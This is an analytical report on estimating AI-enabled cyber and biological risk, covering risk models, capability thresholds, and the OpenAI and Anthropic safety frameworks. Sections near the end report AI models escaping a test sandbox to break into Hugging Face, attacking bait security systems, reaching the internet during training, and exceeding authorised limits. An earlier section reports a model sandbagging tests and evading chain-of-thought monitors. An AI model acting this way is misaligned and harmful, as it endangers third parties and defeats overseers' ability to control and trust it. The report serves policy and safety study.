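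The Shapley value of a factor is its average contribution over every possible order of changing the factors from their baseline values to their values with AI. Murray and colleagues apply this method to the logarithm of the risk. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each factor contributes the same amount in any order. That amount is the logarithm of the factor's gain, which is its value with AI divided by its baseline value.

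| Quantity | Baseline | With AI | Gain | Logarithm of gain | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 27% |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 9.6% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 59% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $815,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $206 million | 1.98 | 0.68 | 100% |

If AI made a quantity smaller, for example because gangs wasted time on bad advice, its logarithm and share would be negative. The analysts then divide each logarithm by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms, so that the absolute values of the shares still add up to 100%. They use the same method to split the gain in the chance of success among the steps of the attack.

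A component's share of the uplift can differ from the share of the added damage that a defender would prevent by removing it. The better chance of success accounts for 59% of the uplift, but removing it would cut the yearly damage from about $206 million to about $138 million, eliminating about 67% of the added damage.

### Putting a value on a safeguard

These figures all assume that the gangs have full use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their cyber risk models because users could still get round the refusals of even the leading AI models, which suggested that determined attackers could get most of the help they wanted. They note that an analyst could add a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

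This factor, *q*, should apply only to the damage that AI adds, because a gang that can't use the AI model can still attack without it:

risk with safeguard = baseline + q × (risk with full access − baseline)

Suppose a company introduces identity checks and misuse monitoring, and only 30% of gangs still get full access in a given year. With the figures above, the yearly damage is $104 million + 0.3 × $102 million, or about $135 million. The safeguards therefore prevent about $71 million of damage a year. If they cost $20 million a year, the damage they prevent is enough to justify them, though about $31 million of added yearly damage remains.

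Estimating *q* is the hard part. *q* may be much higher than the share of requests that get past a filter, because gangs can keep trying. It also depends on what other companies offer. If half of the gangs stopped by the safeguards can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, 65% of gangs still get the help they want. The same safeguards then prevent only about $36 million of damage a year.

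## Have capability thresholds worked as decision rules?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies based their release decisions mainly on capability thresholds rather than on estimates of this kind. They treated several models as having reached one:

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Some Claude models (Anthropic) | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Added filters for dangerous content and tighter security |
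| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology | Turned on its safeguards for High biological capability |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cyber | Added monitoring, and identity checks for some users |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | Delayed some work and limited access to the strongest cyber functions |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | First of two for chemical and biological weapons | Kept protections that it already had |

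In the first three cases, the company acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

### Ratings made as a precaution

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the standard for a High rating. In tests, the agent scored above 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, a level only the top fifth of PhD experts reach, but below the typical expert's 42% on questions about errors in laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could cut days of research to minutes, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

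OpenAI's earlier models had come close to the threshold. The company reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single one looked important, so it gave the agent a High rating. From then on, its case for releasing such models depended on its safeguards as well as on what the models could not do. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises this caution as an example for other developers.

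For cyber attacks, OpenAI set a minimum score on each of three tests: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model with High capability should pass all three, but passing them does not prove High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But when Irregular, a security company, tested it on another set of multi-stage attacks, it solved none.

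OpenAI had withheld a High rating from the predecessor because its results were too inconsistent. On the web-flaw challenges, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be luck. The improvement on the network attacks was larger, but fixed pass marks will always produce some cases this close.

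The High rating affected ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model. Users who often work on risky tasks, such as searching for flaws in well-protected systems, must verify their identity to keep full access.

"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, but it covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $500 million of damage a year if the model had the dangerous capability. If there is a 30% chance that it does, the safeguards prevent $150 million of damage a year on average, but at 5% they prevent only $25 million, half their cost. A company could not rule out the capability in either case, so the rule would require the safeguards in both. This avoids an argument about the odds, as Karnofsky intended. But once every new model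 passes the available tests, the threshold no longer helps a company tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

The cyber rating also led to a dispute over what OpenAI's rule required. A Californian law in force since January 2026 obliges large AI companies to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the rule's wording ambiguous and had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. OpenAI was therefore interpreting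 its rule while applying it, in a way that allowed the release.

### The first Critical rating

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions during training and testing.

Further tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened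 a file.

OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber work, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for it. The threshold therefore changed the terms of the release and contributed to a delay of some weeks. The delay also had other causes, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and held back its largest training run until 28 August.

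The decision to release still depended on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI also monitors accounts and can stop a task, but it did not publish an estimate of how many attackers would get past all these safeguards.

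OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in one of those layers, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no increase in actual misconduct, but it could be less sure that it would notice one.

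### A laboratory trial with nine successes

The biological ratings depend on how well test scores predict what a novice could do in a laboratory. Researchers tested this in a randomized trial where 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial cannot show whether AI helped. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the success rate with AI runs from about one-fifth of the rate without AI to nearly three times that rate. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it does not exclude a substantial one. It is also a poor guide to how much Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would help, because they came out more than a year after the models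 in the trial.

Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, calls the results ambiguous and points out that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A larger study would give a clearer answer but be harder to organise. Researchers would need about 2,200 volunteers, 14 times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 9.9%.

A risk model would not have avoided this difficulty. In the earlier example of biological attacks, the company's limit allowed an AI model to make each group at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The trial's range runs from well below 1.5 to well above it, so an analyst could not use it to tell whether the AI model met the limit. The analyst could at least state how uncertain the answer was, which a rating of "High" does not convey.

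### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic was the first company to adopt if-then commitments, and in 2026 it dropped the most demanding one. Its original policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 protects mainly against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic has applied it since May 2025. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them as models improved.

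Anthropic described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain this commitment.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pause commitment always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case. Many people still took the pause commitment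 as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

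Another reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. RAND says that meeting its most demanding standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Meeting the standard would probably require help from national security agencies.

The main justification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could seriously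 harm the company.

Ambiguity is the most serious problem for defenders of capability thresholds, because they argue that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The arguments about competition and cost would apply equally to a company that promised to pause when its estimated risk exceeded a limit.

Version 3.0 still contains capability thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such models. A model reaches the second if it can help expert teams make new weapons that could cause far more harm than COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength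 to more uses. It recommends much stronger security for the industry, but does not commit to providing it alone.

This is why the September finding on Claude Opus 5.5 changed little. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second, and the company already had the protections for the first in place.

Anthropic still promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model would qualify if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

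### The risk reports and their critics

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. For each threat, Anthropic describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies heavily on the risk from competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the report.

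With these reports, Anthropic has moved towards the assessment of residual risk that critics of capability thresholds want. But it has not promised to express that risk in numbers or keep it below a stated limit. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

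The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects most strongly to the lack of any check that a model must pass before release. He notes that a report every three to six months is slow for a company that releases a model about every two months. Anthropic must publish an update when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it does not have to delay the release. He also points out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

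Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first. They worried that dropping the pause commitment would make it more likely that Anthropic released models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They later came to view the policy more positively. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the commitment, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk. They thought it was better to drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks.

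Their argument is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but not of if-then commitments. Committing in advance was meant to make a company accept large sacrifices once its models reached a threshold, and Anthropic changed the terms before it reached the thresholds that would have required the largest sacrifices.

### Whether the rules worked or bent

The strongest evidence that the rules worked comes from the same company, Anthropic, which reports that the need to meet ASL-3 led it to develop better filters for dangerous content at reasonable cost. It also credits its policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar rules and with informing the laws that followed. Companies might have built some of these safeguards without a rule, but in each case in the table they either had the safeguards in place or limited access to the model, even when the evidence of danger was uncertain.

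A company could build these safeguards by itself while still selling the model. Where the old rule might have required Anthropic to stop for a long time, Anthropic rewrote the rule. The evidence so far therefore supports capability thresholds as a way to make companies prepare safeguards like these, but gives little reason to expect that a voluntary threshold would keep a valuable model off the market for long.

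The frameworks also leave companies a great deal of freedom. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Outsiders therefore find it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

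These grades come from one side of the argument. The graders worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a company that preferred capability thresholds to numerical limits on risk was bound to lose marks. They also graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic's top score was for a policy it has since replaced.

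### Decisions about behaviour

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which would have required the company to halt their development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he said this could be disputed, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and those in the break-in might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did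 not say whether the models had met the definition. In September it described Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, as its first Critical model.

If OpenAI's ratings were right, models below the highest threshold caused the harm. They caused it during a capability evaluation, and if-then rules depend on such evaluations being a safe way to find out whether a model needs more safeguards.

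A capability rating also does not show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. After the break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left some of the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it had the higher capability rating. This was only one simulation, run by the developer, and the two models might rank differently in another.

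On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In mid-November OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards. By then the delay had lasted about seven weeks, whereas OpenAI had released the original Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical. The longer delay was due to the model's behaviour rather than a new capability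 rating.

### Would a risk model have prevented the break-in?

Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models would not have predicted the events at Hugging Face in July. Each of their scenarios starts with a human attacker who chooses a target, but nobody had told the AI models to attack Hugging Face. An analyst would have needed a separate scenario for accidents during testing.

Such a scenario could be simple. Suppose a company runs 20,000 hacking tests a month, and in one of every 10,000 the model breaks out and attacks an outside computer. The company should expect two such attacks a month, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the chance would still be about 18% a month. Even a very rough estimate would have given the company a strong reason to improve its test environment.

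The company would still have needed some evidence for the rate. A simulation with bait, like the one OpenAI built after the break-in, could have provided that evidence beforehand, but only if someone had thought of the scenario. The calculation adds little in a case like this, because a company that had thought of the danger could simply have cut its test computers off from the internet, as OpenAI has since done for the training of its frontier models.

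Numbers would have been more useful for GPT-6.1 Astra, because holding a model back has large downsides and OpenAI had to decide how reliable the model needed to be. That depends on how often the model would exceed its authority in daily use, how often the monitors would stop it, and how much damage the remaining cases would do. OpenAI has not published these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model was from being reliable enough.

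## What the first models found, and whether to trust them

OpenAI has not published such figures for its AI models, but outside researchers have begun to estimate similar ones. Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyber attack in three cases: without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a future AI that can reliably do the hardest benchmark tasks in the study (the "saturated" level). They describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

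### Nine kinds of attack

| Attack | Attacker | Change in estimated damage with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Lone amateur | Up, more than for any other attack |
| Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | One to three criminals | Up |
| Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | One to three criminals | Up |
| Flooding a company's network with traffic | Gang of about ten | Up |
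| Ransomware against a small firm | Gang of about ten | Up |
| Ransomware against a large firm | Gang of about ten | Down |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Highly skilled state hackers | Up |
| Sabotage of a major power company | Highly skilled state hackers | Up |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Top unit of a leading state | Down |

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small firms, and simulated experts covered the rest. The simulated experts predicted the largest increase for invoice fraud, on the grounds that AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. But the questions described each AI by the hacking tasks it could do, and neither benchmark tests persuasive writing, so the largest increase in the table is for a scenario that the benchmarks cover badly.

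The simulated experts thought the AI of late 2025 could give little help with sophisticated exploits in attacks on a major power company, but that an AI at the saturated level could carry out real ones. If they are right, the danger could stay low through several generations of AI and then rise quickly.

In some scenarios AI increased the damage mainly by attracting more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks succeed more often. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would draw police attention and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to launch them.

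Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would lead attackers to take on larger victims. For ransomware, the estimates gave little sign of this, since AI added gangs attacking small firms but hardly any attacking large ones. For power companies, the results were mixed. At the saturated level, more attackers chose large companies, but the number of successful attacks on large companies grew less than the number on small ones.

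### Why two estimates fell

The simulated experts explained the two falls in the table by saying that the AI tools of late 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They applied this reasoning to the size of the ransom in the large-firm scenario and more widely in the espionage scenario, where it lowered all four quantities in the risk model.

Murray and colleagues found another cause in how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Many baseline ranges are lopsided. The one for the number of gangs attacking small firms, for example, has a most likely value of 10 but a mean of about 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 and gives a narrow range of 8 to 16. The mean is then 12, so the estimate falls by 11% even though the expert expects AI to attract more gangs. If all four quantities fell this much, estimated damage would fall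 by 38% (1 − (12/13.5)⁴).

The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered these attackers. The narrow ranges probably also held down some of the estimates that rose. In the data theft, password theft and traffic flooding scenarios, the ranges lowered some quantities, but increases in others outweighed these reductions.

### Human and simulated experts

Both panels estimated the scenario of ransomware against small firms, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

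Differences like these multiply. If the simulated experts put two quantities 70% lower than the humans did and agreed on everything else, their total would be about one-eleventh of the humans' (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In the study, the two panels' estimates of the increase in damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places, with the humans always higher. At the level representing late 2025, the humans gave higher estimates even though they assumed a weaker AI. Their estimates assumed an AI that could solve a Cybench puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the simulated experts' assumed one that could solve a 43-minute puzzle.

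Murray and colleagues think their results can still support relative judgements, such as which danger to deal with first. That works if the simulated experts underestimate every scenario by a similar factor. But their estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities and far lower for quantities, so they may understate the danger most where AI mainly increases the number of attackers or attempts. This bias could partly explain why Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts was never the largest source of change.

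Some of the simulated experts' estimates of danger also fell as the tasks got harder, which the question ruled out because each level of AI could do everything that the levels below it could. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this may mean only that the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated all five and repeated its mistakes.

The human panel also had problems. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, and apparently ignored it, while another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts also have reason to be less confident when their answers are far from the group's. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with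 the group as when they agreed.

Many of the disagreements were about crime rather than AI. Some experts doubted that better AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because technical skill was not the main barrier. LockBit, for example, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts replied that new gangs could start alone with old ransomware code that was freely available. But victims take a threat more seriously when they have heard of the gang, and a new gang would have to build that reputation. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom, and a benchmark of software flaws can't settle this question or the one about new gangs.

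The human estimates of quantities spread further apart as the AI in the question became more capable, and the mean damage was above the middle half of the results. A mean ends up that high when a few very large values pull it up. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks AI will multiply it by 50. The mean of their estimates is that damage will be more than seven times as high, which none of the nine expects. A regulator who sees only the mean would not know that one expert's estimate had raised it so much.

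### From a test score to a level of AI

Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. Their questions to experts assumed an AI that could do every task up to a certain rank and none beyond it. To estimate the danger from the AI of late 2025, they had to decide which rank matched its ability. No rank matched exactly, because the best AI system with published results had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st.

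The researchers added up the five ranks, which gave 113. They then added the ranks in order, starting from the easiest task, and stopped before the sum passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to do tasks 1 to 14.

It had solved only two of those 14 tasks, so the method gave it credit for 12 easier tasks it had failed, in exchange for three harder ones it had solved. An AI that solves a few hard tasks but fails many easy ones may help a criminal in quite different ways from one that is reliable up to a fixed level of difficulty. The system also had three attempts at each task, which made it look more reliable than it was. But the BountyBench results did not include newer AI models, so Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimated the AI of late 2025 overall.

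There were fewer problems with Cybench, where three ways of turning the overall score into a level gave almost the same result. Cybench scores had also risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, although the second figure covers only 37 of the tasks.

### How firm the baseline is

Some critics object that numerical estimates make guesses look like measurements. For example, the baseline for ransomware against small firms has a published total of $102 million a year, but several of the judgements behind that figure could have been different.

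One of them is the number of attempts each gang makes in a year. Two of the three estimates of this number assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished risk model is 6.4%. The first uses records suggesting about 35 successes a year per gang, which would take 350 attempts at a 10% success rate but about 547 at 6.4%. The second assumes 12 ransom payments a year, with 30% of victims paying, which would take 400 attempts at 10% (12 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.3) but 625 at 6.4%. Both corrected figures are above 500, the high end of Murray and colleagues' range.

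The researchers relied mainly on the third estimate, based on working time, but this estimate also depends on judgement. They calculated that a gang could manage six attempts a week, then halved this because they thought it was too many for ten people to organise. Using the records of successful attacks instead would have given 35 successes per gang per year and a baseline of about $285 million (10 gangs × 35 × $815,000), nearly three times the published figure.

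The size of the ransom is also uncertain. In a survey by the security company Sophos, the average payment by firms of this size was $106,000. Murray and colleagues treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio between the mean and median ransom demand in an earlier survey, to get a mean of $550,000. But they also describe the gang as hoping for about $100,000. If $106,000 were the true mean, total damage would fall by only 16%, because most of the cost is recovery, but the gangs' income would fall by about four-fifths. The researchers compared their model with worldwide ransoms by applying it to all ransomware criminals. With the smaller ransom, that calculation would give about $120 million a year, far below the published estimate of $813 million. The larger ransom therefore fits that estimate better, unless gangs make many more attempts than assumed in the risk model.

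Murray and colleagues answer the charge of false precision by arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, anyone who reads the published working can see that the 10% assumption conflicts with the 6.4% figure and calculate how much difference it makes. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but no reason to think that $102 million is close to the truth.

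### Asking about total damage instead

A simpler method would be to describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could use everything they knew about the AI model instead of just two benchmark scores. For Anthropic's Mythos, they could consider the software flaws it had already found. They could also allow for effects that the risk model leaves out, such as companies spending more on security after a series of attacks.

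Supporters of the detailed method answer that experts find narrow questions easier. An expert asked for a single figure for yearly damage must decide which attacks to count, then estimate how well victims will defend themselves and how many criminals will have the AI. Two experts might both answer $1 billion while imagining different attacks. A single total also doesn't help a company choose safeguards. Some research on expert judgement from the 1980s and 1990s favoured breaking a question into parts, but it did not cover risks from AI.

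Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. Suppose two experts agree that AI would raise the chance of a successful attack from 6% to 10% if defences stayed the same. One expects them to stay the same, but the other expects firms to respond so strongly that the number of successful attacks hardly changes. If the designer of a risk model asks only about the chance of success with current defences, the model will show agreement even though the experts disagree about the danger. The designer will have assumed an answer to the most important question, how defences will change, without asking the experts.

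This is a serious objection to using the totals, but it matters less when a company wants to find the weakest step in an attack or compare two safeguards. Researchers could also ask the same experts both kinds of question. If the risk model gave $200 million and the direct answers averaged $2 billion, the researchers could ask the experts what the model had missed.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

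The risk models mostly treat the quantities as independent, so a higher chance of success does not attract more gangs. Links between quantities also matter when their values are uncertain. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 gangs, and the chance of success is either 5% or 15%, with each value equally likely. If the two quantities are independent and each gang makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 2 (20 × 10%). If many gangs and a high chance of success always go together, an analyst who assumes independence will underestimate both the average, which is 2.5, and the probability of the worst combination, which is 50% rather than 25%.

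Murray and colleagues include some of the links between quantities indirectly. Each simulation run takes all its values from one expert, and a better benchmark score can raise several quantities at once. To include the other links, they would have to ask the experts how strongly each quantity affects the others. If the experts estimated this badly, the results might be worse than if those links were left out.

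The risk models also assume that defences do not improve. In the example from the method, AI raised yearly ransomware damage from $104 million to $206 million. Suppose small firms used AI to fix flaws faster and cut the gang's chance of getting into a network from 60% to 40%. Damage would fall by a third, to about $137 million, reversing most of the increase. Murray and colleagues left such responses out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of a small firm with no security staff, but large software companies can find and fix flaws in products that thousands of small firms use.

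Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cl0p gang used to steal victims' files and lock the originals, but now often only steals them. If other gangs did the same, the estimated damage would fall even though victims kept paying ransoms, because the risk model counts only attacks that both steal and lock files.

### Rare losses and unimagined threats

Most successful attacks in the ransomware scenario cost a firm less than a few million dollars. A very small share could be far worse, for instance if the ransomware spread through a supplier to hundreds of other companies. If one successful attack in 1,000 did $2 billion of damage, 128 successful attacks a year would carry about a 12% chance of at least one such disaster. These rare attacks would add $256 million to average yearly damage, more than doubling the baseline. An expert who gives a likely range for the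 damage from one attack could easily leave them out.

Murray and colleagues think separate estimates of extreme losses would probably be more accurate. They add that a decision-maker may care more about the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount than about expected harm. Their simulations describe the average year, so they do not give that chance for a single year. In the example above, even if the experts were certain that damage averaged $360 million a year, most years would have about $104 million of damage and a few would have more than $2 billion.

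Attacks that have never happened are harder still to include. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, so multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. An analyst would have to invent a number of attackers instead of estimating how much a known number would grow. An attack that nobody has thought of can't be included at all, because there is no scenario to quantify.

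Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI. They start from a standard insurance formula in which total losses up to time *t* are:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. If a disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. But nobody can estimate how often a disaster happens or what it costs without first describing it. People also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen.

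They propose that one group keep writing detailed stories of possible disasters while insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They take the idea from an American government programme on terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one example, a car bomb in central Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city. The scenario specifies the size of the bomb, the wind direction and the area affected.

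Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a disaster from the third group to the second, so underwriters can quantify its risk. In their mathematical model, under certain assumptions about costs, using these stories gives better risk estimates than relying on past events alone. They also expect the stories to calm some exaggerated fears, because a vague catastrophe may look less likely once someone has to write down every step leading to it.

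The Atlanta exercise is easier than what Carpenter and colleagues want for AI. Insurers estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, and they can look up which buildings they cover. The underwriters of an AI disaster would also have to estimate how likely it was, usually without any similar event to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. It would make the list of scenarios longer, but no one would know how much of the total risk was still missing from it.

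### Checking the estimates against events

When Murray and colleagues published their nine risk models, nobody had tested them against records of real incidents. The main checks were expert reviews and the comparison with worldwide ransoms, which covered only part of one baseline.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks for estimating cyber risk, with AI-assisted phishing as its example. It emphasises that analysts should keep updating the network as evidence arrives. One way is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert.

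Suppose an expert thinks 20% of people would click on a link in a phishing email written by AI, and the analyst gives this estimate the same weight as 50 real emails, so that it counts as 10 clicks. If a trial of 200 emails then produces 70 clicks, the combined estimate is 80 out of 250, or 32%. If the expert had been more confident and the analyst had counted the estimate as 1,000 emails, the result would be only 22.5%. An overconfident initial estimate can therefore outweigh good evidence for a long time.

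Jackson and colleagues think a risk model needs more testing than asking experts whether they agree with it. Their suggested tests include whether its steps match what is known about real attacks, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether its results agree with other evidence, such as red teams' findings. The nine risk models do fairly well on the first test because they take their steps from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They do worse on the second because they include no benchmark for persuasion and do not account for improvements in defences.

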